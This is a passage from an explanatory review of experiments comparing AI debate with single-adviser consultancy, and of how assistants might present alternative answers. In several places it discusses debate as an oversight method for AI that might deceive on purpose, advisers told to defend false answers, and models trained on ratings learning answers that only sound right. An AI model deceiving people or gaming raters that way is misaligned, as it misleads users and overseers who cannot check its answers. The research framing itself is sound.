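| People | 84% of 154 sessions | 74% of 96 sessions |
| GPT-4 | 78% of 87 sessions | 80% of 76 sessions |

With human advisers, the 10-point difference was only just statistically significant. The researchers added consultancy about four months after they started collecting debates, so the mix of participants differed slightly. With GPT-4 advisers, there was no detectable difference.

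Debates with human advisers were about a third shorter than consultancies and showed judges less of the story (3.5% on average, against 5.8%), yet judges decided better. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an opponent who has read the story doesn't refute it, so debaters need fewer quotations. If so, having an opponent could help the judge even when the opponent has nothing to add.

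The judges' mistakes fit this explanation. In 52% of the wrong judgments after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. An opponent would have had a reason to quote that evidence. After debates, the most common problem (46%) was that the debater with the right answer hadn't used important evidence from the story. In a quarter of the wrong judgments after debate, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply.

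GPT-4 was a poor debater. About 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people, and judges rated it much lower for engaging with its opponent's arguments. It was also poor at persuading judges of wrong answers. When GPT-4 acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer misled judges 40% of the time.

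*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of task with AI advisers that argued better. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one that a model rated most persuasive. A tool checked the advisers' quotations against the story and marked each one as verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones. Debates lasted three rounds. The judges were paid annotators selected for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another, not for accuracy.

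People judged correctly 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy, and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Debate was significantly better than consultancy whether judges could ask questions or only read a finished transcript. Asking questions during a debate let judges direct the advisers to whatever they were unsure about, but it made no difference to accuracy. Reading a debate may help a person as much as taking part in one.

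In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were. The judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. In debates, the adviser with the right answer gained more from better arguing, presumably because the story supported its case. Consultants improved mostly at defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest this is because the models had been trained to be helpful and honest, so they already argued well for right answers. If people respond as the AI judges did, debate should become more useful as models improve, and a lone adviser that might be lying should become more dangerous.

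This result depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that supported it, and a judge who couldn't read the story would have no way to find out. The opponent could object, but the judge still wouldn't know which debater to believe.

It is also unclear how much of debate's advantage comes from rebuttal. Every debate includes an advocate for the right answer, but only half of the consultancies do. Two opening arguments without replies would also always include one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested the effects of an opposing voice and of rebuttal separately, using AI judges on coding and logic problems. An independent critic improved judgments in three of five pairings of models, but further rounds of reply made no measurable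 difference.

### Questions about the real world

People who ask an AI about health or science often already have an opinion, and they may keep it whatever the advisers say. Judges in the story experiments had no such opinions because the stories were new to them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the advisers and cited reference sources it was given for each claim. Unlike in the story experiments, the researchers didn't hide a single decisive text from the judges. Judges answered before and after three rounds of debate, in sessions of about 11 minutes.

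| Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (448) | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy (448) | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The 10-point difference in final accuracy was statistically significant. It was larger among people with mainstream views (71% against 56%) than among sceptics (69% against 64%), where it could be due to chance. People with mainstream views were no better protected against a misleading consultant, even though their general beliefs agreed with the scientific consensus. Someone can be right about masks or vaccines in general and still not know whether a detailed claim about them is true, so a fluent adviser can mislead them.

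*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) departed further from the story experiments. Its questions concerned ten developments in science and technology that many people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and printing human organs. The advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, and argued from the model's existing knowledge. They had no hidden text, and no tool checked their quotations.

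In one debate, the advisers argued over whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had funded research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. The first adviser cited the British-French airliner Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The second replied that a country can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The reply is wrong, as anyone who remembers Concorde can see, but a judge who doesn't remember it has to decide which adviser is making things up.

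The study included 507 people, but most discussed their answers in groups or answered a different question after the debate. Only 92 read a debate and then judged the same question again alone, and 80 questioned a consultant.

| Result | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
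| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, and the small decline after consultancy was not. That doesn't establish that debate was better than consultancy, because the two groups started 10 points apart. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so about 9 points of its 16-point improvement would have come from reaching that level. Part of the starting gap arose because 60% of the consultancy group held the right general belief about their topic, compared with 51% of the debate group.

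Carro and colleagues report a test of each group's change in accuracy, but no test comparing the two formats for human judges. In a rough comparison using the published counts, final accuracy was 8.9 points higher after debate, but a difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The difference between the two groups' improvements would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, but this comparison favours the debate group because it started with low accuracy. The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% was also not clearly better than guessing.

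Separating people by their first answer accounts for the unequal start. Among those who began with the right answer, 4 of 38 gave it up after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 after a consultancy with a single adviser, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Debate did not lead to more corrections, since 19 of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer corrected it after a debate, compared with 16 of 39 after a consultancy.

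The COVID-19 experiment shows the same pattern. Rahman and colleagues found that fewer people abandoned a right answer after debate than after consultancy, whether they had started with low, moderate or high confidence. Among people who had started with a wrong answer, correction rates were similar in the two formats, and the differences could be due to chance. This changes what the results mean for advice, because most of the harm that debate prevented came from consultants whom the researchers had told to defend a false answer.

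The experiments also suggest that debate works best when judges can rely on the evidence. Accuracy after debate was 84–88% when judges saw verified quotations from a story they could not read (though 78% when GPT-4 debated), 70% with cited sources and 58% with neither. The questions and the people also differed, so the lack of verified evidence may explain only part of the decline. The experiment with neither used the most advanced models as advisers, but their skill did not make up for the lack of verified evidence.

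Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate about one fact helps people judge another fact on the same topic. Of 89 people, 58.4% were right, which was not significantly better than guessing, so this is weak evidence that people learn something general from a debate. Other participants did about as well on the question the advisers had debated. With AI judges, the effect of debate ranged from clear gains to clear losses, depending on the model.

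### How confident judges became

Debate left judges better calibrated than consultancy did in three of these experiments. Michael and colleagues grouped judgments by stated confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. With human advisers, the gap was 11 percentage points after debate and 17 after consultancy. With GPT-4 as the adviser, it was 16 after debate and 17 after consultancy. Even after human debates, judges were right only 88% of the time when they gave an answer at least a 95% probability.

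In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges were somewhat underconfident after debate. They were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of the judgments they made after reading a finished debate, and 94% of those judgments were right. A person could use a confidence threshold like this to decide when to act on a debate and when to look for better evidence.

Rahman and colleagues report Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Constant 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debate and much worse after consultancy. Judges' greater accuracy after debate explains only part of the gap. If every judge's confidence had equalled their group's accuracy, the scores would have been 0.21 and 0.24. Overconfidence, especially among judgments made with more than 80% confidence, accounts for most of the rest.

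Confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose in both of Carro and colleagues' groups, from 58 to 68 after debate and from 57 to 73 after consultancy, even though consultancy had not improved accuracy. An adviser that nobody contradicts can evidently make people surer without making them more accurate. Discussing a debate with other people after reading it had a similar effect, with average confidence rising from 66 to 71 while accuracy stayed at about 62–63%.

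People were right more often when they were highly confident. Carro and colleagues pooled the answers people gave just after a debate, combining those who had read it alone with those who went on to discuss it. Overall, 61% of the answers were right. Only 28% had a confidence of at least 85, and 75% of those were right. A person who felt very sure after one of these debates still had less reason to be than the judges who had seen verified quotations.

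Debate might not improve calibration compared with an adviser that is usually right. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, where the AI was right three times in four, showing arguments for both answers made calibration worse. In consultancy, by contrast, half of the consultants are wrong, so judges who confidently defer to them are poorly calibrated.

### An adviser that is right half the time

Michael and colleagues made consultants right only half the time to give both formats the same starting odds, since one of two answers is right in each, and to represent a worst case. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings, and if raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model may learn to give answers that only sound right. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way may be right more than half the time. That difference is crucial for someone choosing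 between an ordinary assistant and a debate.

The published results of the COVID-19 experiment let readers estimate how good a single adviser would have to be to match debate. Rahman and colleagues group the 448 consultancy sessions by whether the judge's first answer was right and whether the consultant's answer was right.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | Sessions | Judge right afterwards |
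|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 90% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 75% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 19% |

In total, judges were right in 183 of the 218 sessions with a correct consultant (84%) and in 86 of the 230 with an incorrect one (37%). If the adviser is right with probability *a* and judges behave the same way, their expected accuracy is *a* × 0.84 + (1 − *a*) × 0.37. When *a* is about 70%, this equals the 70.1% accuracy that judges achieved after debate. An adviser that is right more often than that would lead to better decisions than debate, and one that is right 90% of the time would bring judges to 79%.

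Rahman and colleagues do not report this break-even accuracy, which is calculated from the published table. Sampling error in the debate figure alone could put it anywhere from about 60% to 80%, and all the sessions came from the same 68 people. Even so, the estimate is close to the break-even accuracies for two-sided explanations without replies.

This estimate would hardly change if people put more trust in an adviser they knew was usually right, because someone who accepted every answer without reading it would also match debate when the adviser was right about 70% of the time. Trust matters more when the adviser is more accurate than that. If the adviser was right 90% of the time, greater trust could raise people's accuracy from 79% towards 90%.

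A single adviser has to be right more often to match debate when the debaters are more skilled and can quote a verified text. In the experiment with human advisers, judges were right about 60% of the time when the consultant had the wrong answer and 74% of the time overall with consultants. If half of the consultants had the right answer, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with those. On these figures, a single adviser would need to be right about 86% of the time to match the 84% accuracy that judges achieved after debate.

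The GPT-4 sessions show how badly such a calculation can go wrong if people's suspicions change. Judges were less accurate when the GPT-4 consultant was right (74%) than when it was wrong (87%), so the same formula implies that they would do worse with an adviser that was always right than with one that was always wrong. Michael and colleagues suggest that clumsy lies exposed the wrong consultants, while honest consultants could never fully dispel suspicion. People who had learned that the adviser was nearly always right would stop checking for lies.

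A consultant with the wrong answer also differs from a mistaken assistant in that it can see the right answer and has instructions to argue against it. This may lead to skilful concealment, as it did with human consultants, or to obvious contradictions, as it did with GPT-4. An honestly mistaken assistant isn't concealing anything, but it may also give the reader fewer clues. The experiments can't show whether deliberate deception or an honest mistake is harder to catch. Elasky and colleagues avoided the problem by letting each AI adviser defend the answer it had reached itself, and debate still helped some of their AI judges. None of these experiments with people made that comparison.

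A simpler standard for judging debate is how often a model answers correctly on its own. In Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges, a model that could read the whole story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, so a person who just accepted its answer would probably have done better than the 88% people achieved after debate. The gap is much larger for the science questions. Without debate, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement about 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93%, while people who read a debate got 57.6% right. Those debates were between two copies of a strong model, but the format prevented either copy from giving its own answer.

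Debate also had the advantage that the researchers knew the right answer and assigned it to one of the advisers. An everyday assistant couldn't guarantee that, because with seven exercises to choose from, both of Natalie's advisers might be defending wrong ones.

The comparison changes if the AI might be deceiving people on purpose. Its accuracy on questions people can check would then be a poor guide to its accuracy on those they can't, so they would have no safe basis for accepting its answers. Irving and colleagues designed debate for this case, and it is reasonable here to test debate against a consultant that lies half the time. But it is also uncertain whether debate would work in this case. Khan and colleagues note that their models had been trained in ways that favour honesty, and that debate may work less well with models inclined to deceive.

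## When and how an AI assistant should offer alternatives

Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets one reply rather than a debate, and the company behind the chatbot decides how much of that reply should cover other possible answers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both published long documents about how they want their models to behave.

### What developers ask of their models

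Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an assistant should answer directly first, then "when appropriate" give its reasons and the alternatives it considered. On factual questions, it should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. When a topic has several serious views, it should give the best arguments for each, but in proportion to how widely people accept them and how good the evidence is. When there is no valid opposing view, it shouldn't pretend to be neutral. An assistant that followed these rules would avoid most of the false balance in Koehler's experiment, because it wouldn't give the view of 2% of economists as much room as the view of 93%.

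OpenAI is more cautious about medical, legal and financial questions, where it wants the assistant to inform people but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In one example, someone gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. A good reply names a sudden drop in blood pressure as the typical cause, mentions common reasons for it, such as dehydration and some medicines, and explains when to see a doctor. A reply that only states the diagnosis breaks the rules. In another example, someone asks whether to buy a company's shares. The assistant declines to give direct advice on the shares, but notes that broad index funds suit most people better than individual stocks. It also offers a two-sided explanation that makes the case for and against the company.

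OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Showing a rival answer is one way to hedge, so the ranking describes the same trade-off as the break-even accuracy. Hedging makes the outcome worse when the answer is right and better when it is wrong. The ranking doesn't give the size of either effect, so it doesn't show how unsure a model should be before it hedges. OpenAI's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the person does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could do serious harm.

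These rules come from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and clarified how assistants should handle questions based on a false premise.

Anthropic bases similar instructions on honesty. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, and to represent several views where there is no empirical or moral consensus. They also consider it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people.

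A two-sided explanation is a poor default for factual questions. Claude may keep an opinion to itself, but it may not create a false impression through selective emphasis or framing. Making two answers look equally strong could mislead people if Claude had good grounds for preferring one. If a person asks for counterarguments, Claude can write them without being dishonest, since both know that it is not giving its own view. Askell and Carlsmith also accept that people will depend on AI for things they can't check, as they depend on a good encyclopedia, but they want that trust to change with how reliable the AI is. Attaching an alternative to every answer would make this harder, because people couldn't tell the assistant's firm answers from its guesses.

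Both documents describe what the companies want from their models, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may fall short of it. When OpenAI tested how well its models follow the *Model Spec*, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover every kind of rule, so they don't show how often the models mention an alternative when they should.

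Commercial pressure favours short replies. In January 2026, OpenAI cut the time one of its models spends thinking because users preferred faster responses. It announced in March that a model update would reduce unnecessary caveats, and in May that another update would result in fewer overly long answers. None of these changes was aimed at alternatives, but routinely discussing a second answer would work against all of them.

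### Two responses on one screen

Some products show two responses side by side. A few do this to help the user, while others do it to collect data on which response people prefer.

Microsoft's Researcher, an AI agent that writes reports from the web and a company's own files, has a mode of the first kind called Model Council. According to Microsoft, it sends the same question to a GPT model and a Claude model. The user gets both full reports and a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each one adds. The summary addresses Miller's complaint about systems that give two complete explanations and leave people to find the difference. Microsoft says it wants users to be able to choose an output, or combine the two, "with higher confidence". Higher confidence would benefit users only if they were also right more often. Two long reports are also the kind of material that people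 in Jain and colleagues' experiment seem to have ignored.

Most users of Researcher will see a feature called Critique rather than Model Council, because Critique is the default when users let the software choose the model. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) describes Critique as a feature in which Claude checks ChatGPT's draft for mistakes, so the reader doesn't have to judge between two reports.

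The AI search company Perplexity has a product also called Model Council. Thomson Reuters describes it as sending each question to three models and using a fourth to combine their replies into one answer. Its selling point is that disagreement between the models serves as a warning. This is useful, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right if the models share mistakes.

The other kind of display looks similar but collects feedback for the developer. In Google AI Studio, a tool for building software with Google's models, users occasionally see two responses to their prompt and choose the one they prefer. Google uses these votes to help learn which outputs people find most helpful, according to its *Feedback* policy. It records the prompt, both responses and the choice.

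ChatGPT has shown users similar requests. *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes a notice telling the user that they are giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT and should pick a response. Another post, *Stupid Feature*, complains about two responses that differed only in the capitalization of the first word. It adds that both responses were often completely wrong, which left the user to choose between two bad options.

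A voting screen is a poor aid to decisions because the company didn't design it for that purpose. The user picks the response they prefer without learning why the two differ or which is more likely to be right. If the responses disagree on a fact, that may still warn the user to be careful, but a user in a hurry might assume the response they voted for is correct. The votes are also weak evidence about what helps people decide. Ahn and Alikhani's participants preferred explanations for reasons that had little to do with accuracy, and a non-expert who can't tell which response is true can only vote for the one that seems better.

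### Four replies to one question

Suppose someone asks why their smoke alarm chirps once a minute. The usual cause is a low battery, but an alarm at the end of its working life, typically about ten years, can make much the same sound. An assistant could reply in at least four ways.

| Reply | What the person reads | What happens if the alarm is in fact worn out |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with sources | The battery is low and needs replacing, with a link to the maker's manual | They change the battery, and find the real cause only if they read the manual or the chirping continues |
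| Recommendation with its strongest rival | It is probably the battery rather than the alarm's age, but the date on the back will show whether the alarm is over ten years old and needs replacing | They see the right answer and a way to check it |
| Two arguments without a verdict | A case for a low battery and an equally long case for a worn-out alarm | They see the right answer but don't know which one the AI thinks more likely |
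| Alternatives only when the AI is unsure | Only the battery if they have said the alarm is two years old, or both causes if they haven't given its age | They see the right answer unless the AI was wrongly sure of the battery |

People who favour showing alternatives would have the assistant give its recommendation along with the strongest alternative. A low battery explains a chirping alarm well, so someone who reads only about the battery has no reason to ask what else could cause it. Naming another possible cause prompts that question, and the reader can still see from the recommendation which cause is more likely.

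Supporters of a single answer would have the AI link to the manual without offering an alternative, because the battery is usually to blame and anyone who opens the manual can settle the matter. They could also accept a reply that adds the alternative only when the AI is unsure, since this has no drawback when the AI has good reason to be confident.

Of the four, the two arguments come closest to what Miller proposes because they contain no recommendation, but his system would also list evidence against each cause, such as a battery fitted last week. He would probably not use evaluative AI for such a minor decision.

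For this question, giving the recommendation with its rival looks best because the rival comes with a quick check, though this is an inference and not a test result. In Si and colleagues' experiment, an opposing argument did harm when the AI was right because many readers could not tell which argument to believe. Someone who can turn the alarm over and read the date does not have this problem. Suppose a rival with a quick check still rescued 21 decisions in 100 when the AI was wrong, but spoiled only 2 in 100 when it was right. The break-even accuracy would rise from 60% to about 91% (0.21 ÷ 0.23), so the rival would be worth mentioning even if the AI were right nine times in ten.

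Comparing two answers would help less with a question like where Joe Torre ranks among baseball managers. An assistant could say that he ranks fifth and that some people might think he ranks third, but the second figure gives the reader nothing to check. A link to the ranking would help more than any discussion of the other answer.

### Offering alternatives only when the AI is unsure

The fact-checking results allow an estimate of how much a selective policy would help. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time on four fifths of the questions people ask and 40% of the time on the rest, which makes its overall accuracy 84%. If people responded as they did in Si and colleagues' experiment, their accuracy would be as follows.

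| What people see | Easier four fifths | Hardest fifth | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer explanation every time | 84.4% | 55.8% | 78.7% |
| Two-sided explanation every time | 72.2% | 62.8% | 70.3% |
| Two-sided explanation only on the hardest fifth | 84.4% | 62.8% | 80.1% |
| Retrieved passages only on the hardest fifth | 84.4% | 64.0% | 80.3% |

Showing two sides only on hard questions avoids nearly all the damage of showing them every time, but it improves the accuracy of people's decisions by only 1.4 percentage points over a single answer. Of 100 questions, 20 are hard, and the AI gets 12 of those wrong and 8 right. The two-sided explanation corrects about 2.5 decisions among the 12 and causes about 1.1 errors among the 8. Even a much better way of showing alternatives would have a limited effect, because it would appear on only 20 of the 100 questions.

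People would lose far more correct decisions on the easier questions. The AI gets 76 of those 80 right, while people who read its explanations get between 67 and 68 right, mostly because they reject good answers. A clear signal that the AI's confidence is high and justified might therefore add more correct decisions than any way of handling the hard questions. This is also an inference, and it assumes that the AI makes few confident mistakes, since people would catch fewer of those.

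The example also overstates the benefit of the two-sided explanation. On a true-or-false question, an AI that can detect when its answer is right only 40% of the time should give the opposite answer, which is right 60% of the time. With single answers throughout, people would then reach 80.8% accuracy, slightly more than with any policy in the table. A model that can estimate how likely its answers are to be right would never fall below 50% accuracy on true-or-false questions. At 50%, the two-sided explanation would add only 3.5 points on the hard questions, or 0.7 points overall.

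An AI could still be right only 40% of the time if it could detect that a question was hard but not that its own answer was probably wrong. Accuracy could also be this low on questions with many possible answers, where 40% might be the best the AI could achieve. On those questions, however, the alternative shown might also be wrong, and rates measured on true-or-false claims would no longer apply.

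All of this depends on the AI recognising which questions are hard. If it picked 20 questions in 100 at random and gave both sides on those, people's accuracy would fall to 77.0%, below what they achieve with a single answer every time. Their accuracy would beat that single-answer level only if at least 13 of the 20 questions were hard.

The confidence of Jain and colleagues' 2025 fact-checking assistant was a useful but imperfect guide to its accuracy. The assistant was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences on which it was least confident. Its accuracy on all 1,918 sentences implies that it was right on about 92% of the others. A policy of offering alternatives only on those 280 sentences would still have left more than half of its roughly 236 mistakes unchallenged.

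An accuracy of 60.5% is also almost exactly the break-even accuracy for two-sided explanations, so at Si and colleagues' rates, even a fairly informative confidence score would have produced no gain. When Jain and colleagues tested two opposing outputs on these sentences, people did worse than with one. They did better with quoted evidence, but that gain, if real, would amount to only half a percentage point across all the sentences.

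Evidence from 2026 is no more encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested showing people an AI's top two answers to low-confidence questions. Most of the gain came on questions where the AI's first answer was right, so showing only that answer might have helped as much.

Confidence scores of this kind also differ from the expressions of doubt that a chatbot's user reads. By default, OpenAI wants its assistant to express doubt in ordinary words, such as "I think" or "it might be", and to give percentages only on request. Designers can test a threshold on a score more easily than they can test phrases, and a model can write "I think" whether or not its answer is doubtful. Before using a model's doubt to decide when to show alternatives, developers should therefore measure how often the model is right at each level of confidence, on the kinds of questions its users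 ask.

The threshold should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even accuracy for two-sided explanations rises from 60% to about 82%. OpenAI similarly instructs its models to be more explicit about uncertainty when the stakes are high. In the example above, the AI would still give single answers on the easier questions, where it is right 95% of the time, but it would have a much stronger reason to show alternatives on the hard ones.

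### How to present the alternative

Reasonable evidence suggests that an assistant that mentions an alternative answer should also say which answer it favours. Stating the 97% expert consensus on climate change before a falsely balanced article more than offset the article's effect. Readers given two-sided explanations with no verdict made many fewer correct decisions when the AI was right. The climate result concerns what people thought experts believed, so applying it to an AI's own verdict is partly an inference.

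It is less clear how an assistant should express the strength of that preference. "Probably" may mean 60% to one reader and 90% to another, so a number is more exact. But a number is only as good as the model's calibration, and practised people in Jain and colleagues' experiment did worse with a verdict, its reasoning and a confidence score than with no help. OpenAI suggests that an assistant can name the source of its doubt, with phrases such as "if my sources are correct". That may be more useful than a vague word or a bare percentage because it gives the reader something to check. For example, "It's the battery, if the alarm is less than ten years old" gives the reader an answer, an alternative and a way to decide between them. None of these studies compared such phrases with percentages, so this recommendation is untested.

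Developers disagree about whether the answer or the alternatives should come first. OpenAI wants the answer first. Buçinca and colleagues' explanations began with the foil's advantages, but their experiment didn't vary the order, so it can't show which order works better. The points that follow are inferences. Putting the answer first seems safer for a chatbot, because someone who stops after one sentence will at least have read the more likely answer. Opening with the alternative's strengths might make people take it more seriously, which would help if the AI were wrong. If an assistant gives no verdict, it should vary which side comes first, so that neither answer always benefits from its position.

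Giving both answers equal length makes sense when the assistant offers no verdict, since readers may take the longer case for the stronger one. Once the assistant has stated a preference, equal length could suggest that the question is more open than it is, so OpenAI's rule of giving views attention in proportion to their support fits better. But the rival answer still needs enough space for readers to take it seriously. A good rival dismissed in one clause might have no more effect than the Marlins had on the baseball fans. A sentence on what makes the rival plausible and another on how to tell the two apart will often be enough. The poor results for long paired outputs support brevity only indirectly, because Jain and colleagues did not test a shorter version.

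Links to evidence have the best experimental support, because in Kim and colleagues' experiment they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. When an assistant mentions two answers, it should link to a passage that distinguishes them, such as the page of a manual that lists what each pattern of chirps means. A page that only mentions low batteries would fit either cause. The experiment tested whether links help, but this way of choosing them is an inference. Links still call for care, because physicians who judged that a source supported a wrong answer became much more likely to adopt that answer.

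Being selective also saves reading time. At the reading times in Si and colleagues' experiment, showing passages only for the hardest fifth of claims would raise the average from 1.0 to 1.3 minutes per claim. This small increase is worthwhile if the right claims get the extra time. The passages also did slightly better than opposing arguments in the calculation above.

An assistant could save even more time by giving one answer and offering the strongest alternative on request. This would suit people who already have another answer in mind, because they could name it and the assistant wouldn't have to guess which alternative to compare. It would help less when people don't suspect that the answer might be wrong. In Lu and colleagues' third experiment, most people who could ask for a second opinion never did. When a mistake would be serious and the check is quick, as with the smoke alarm,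 the assistant should mention the alternative without being asked.
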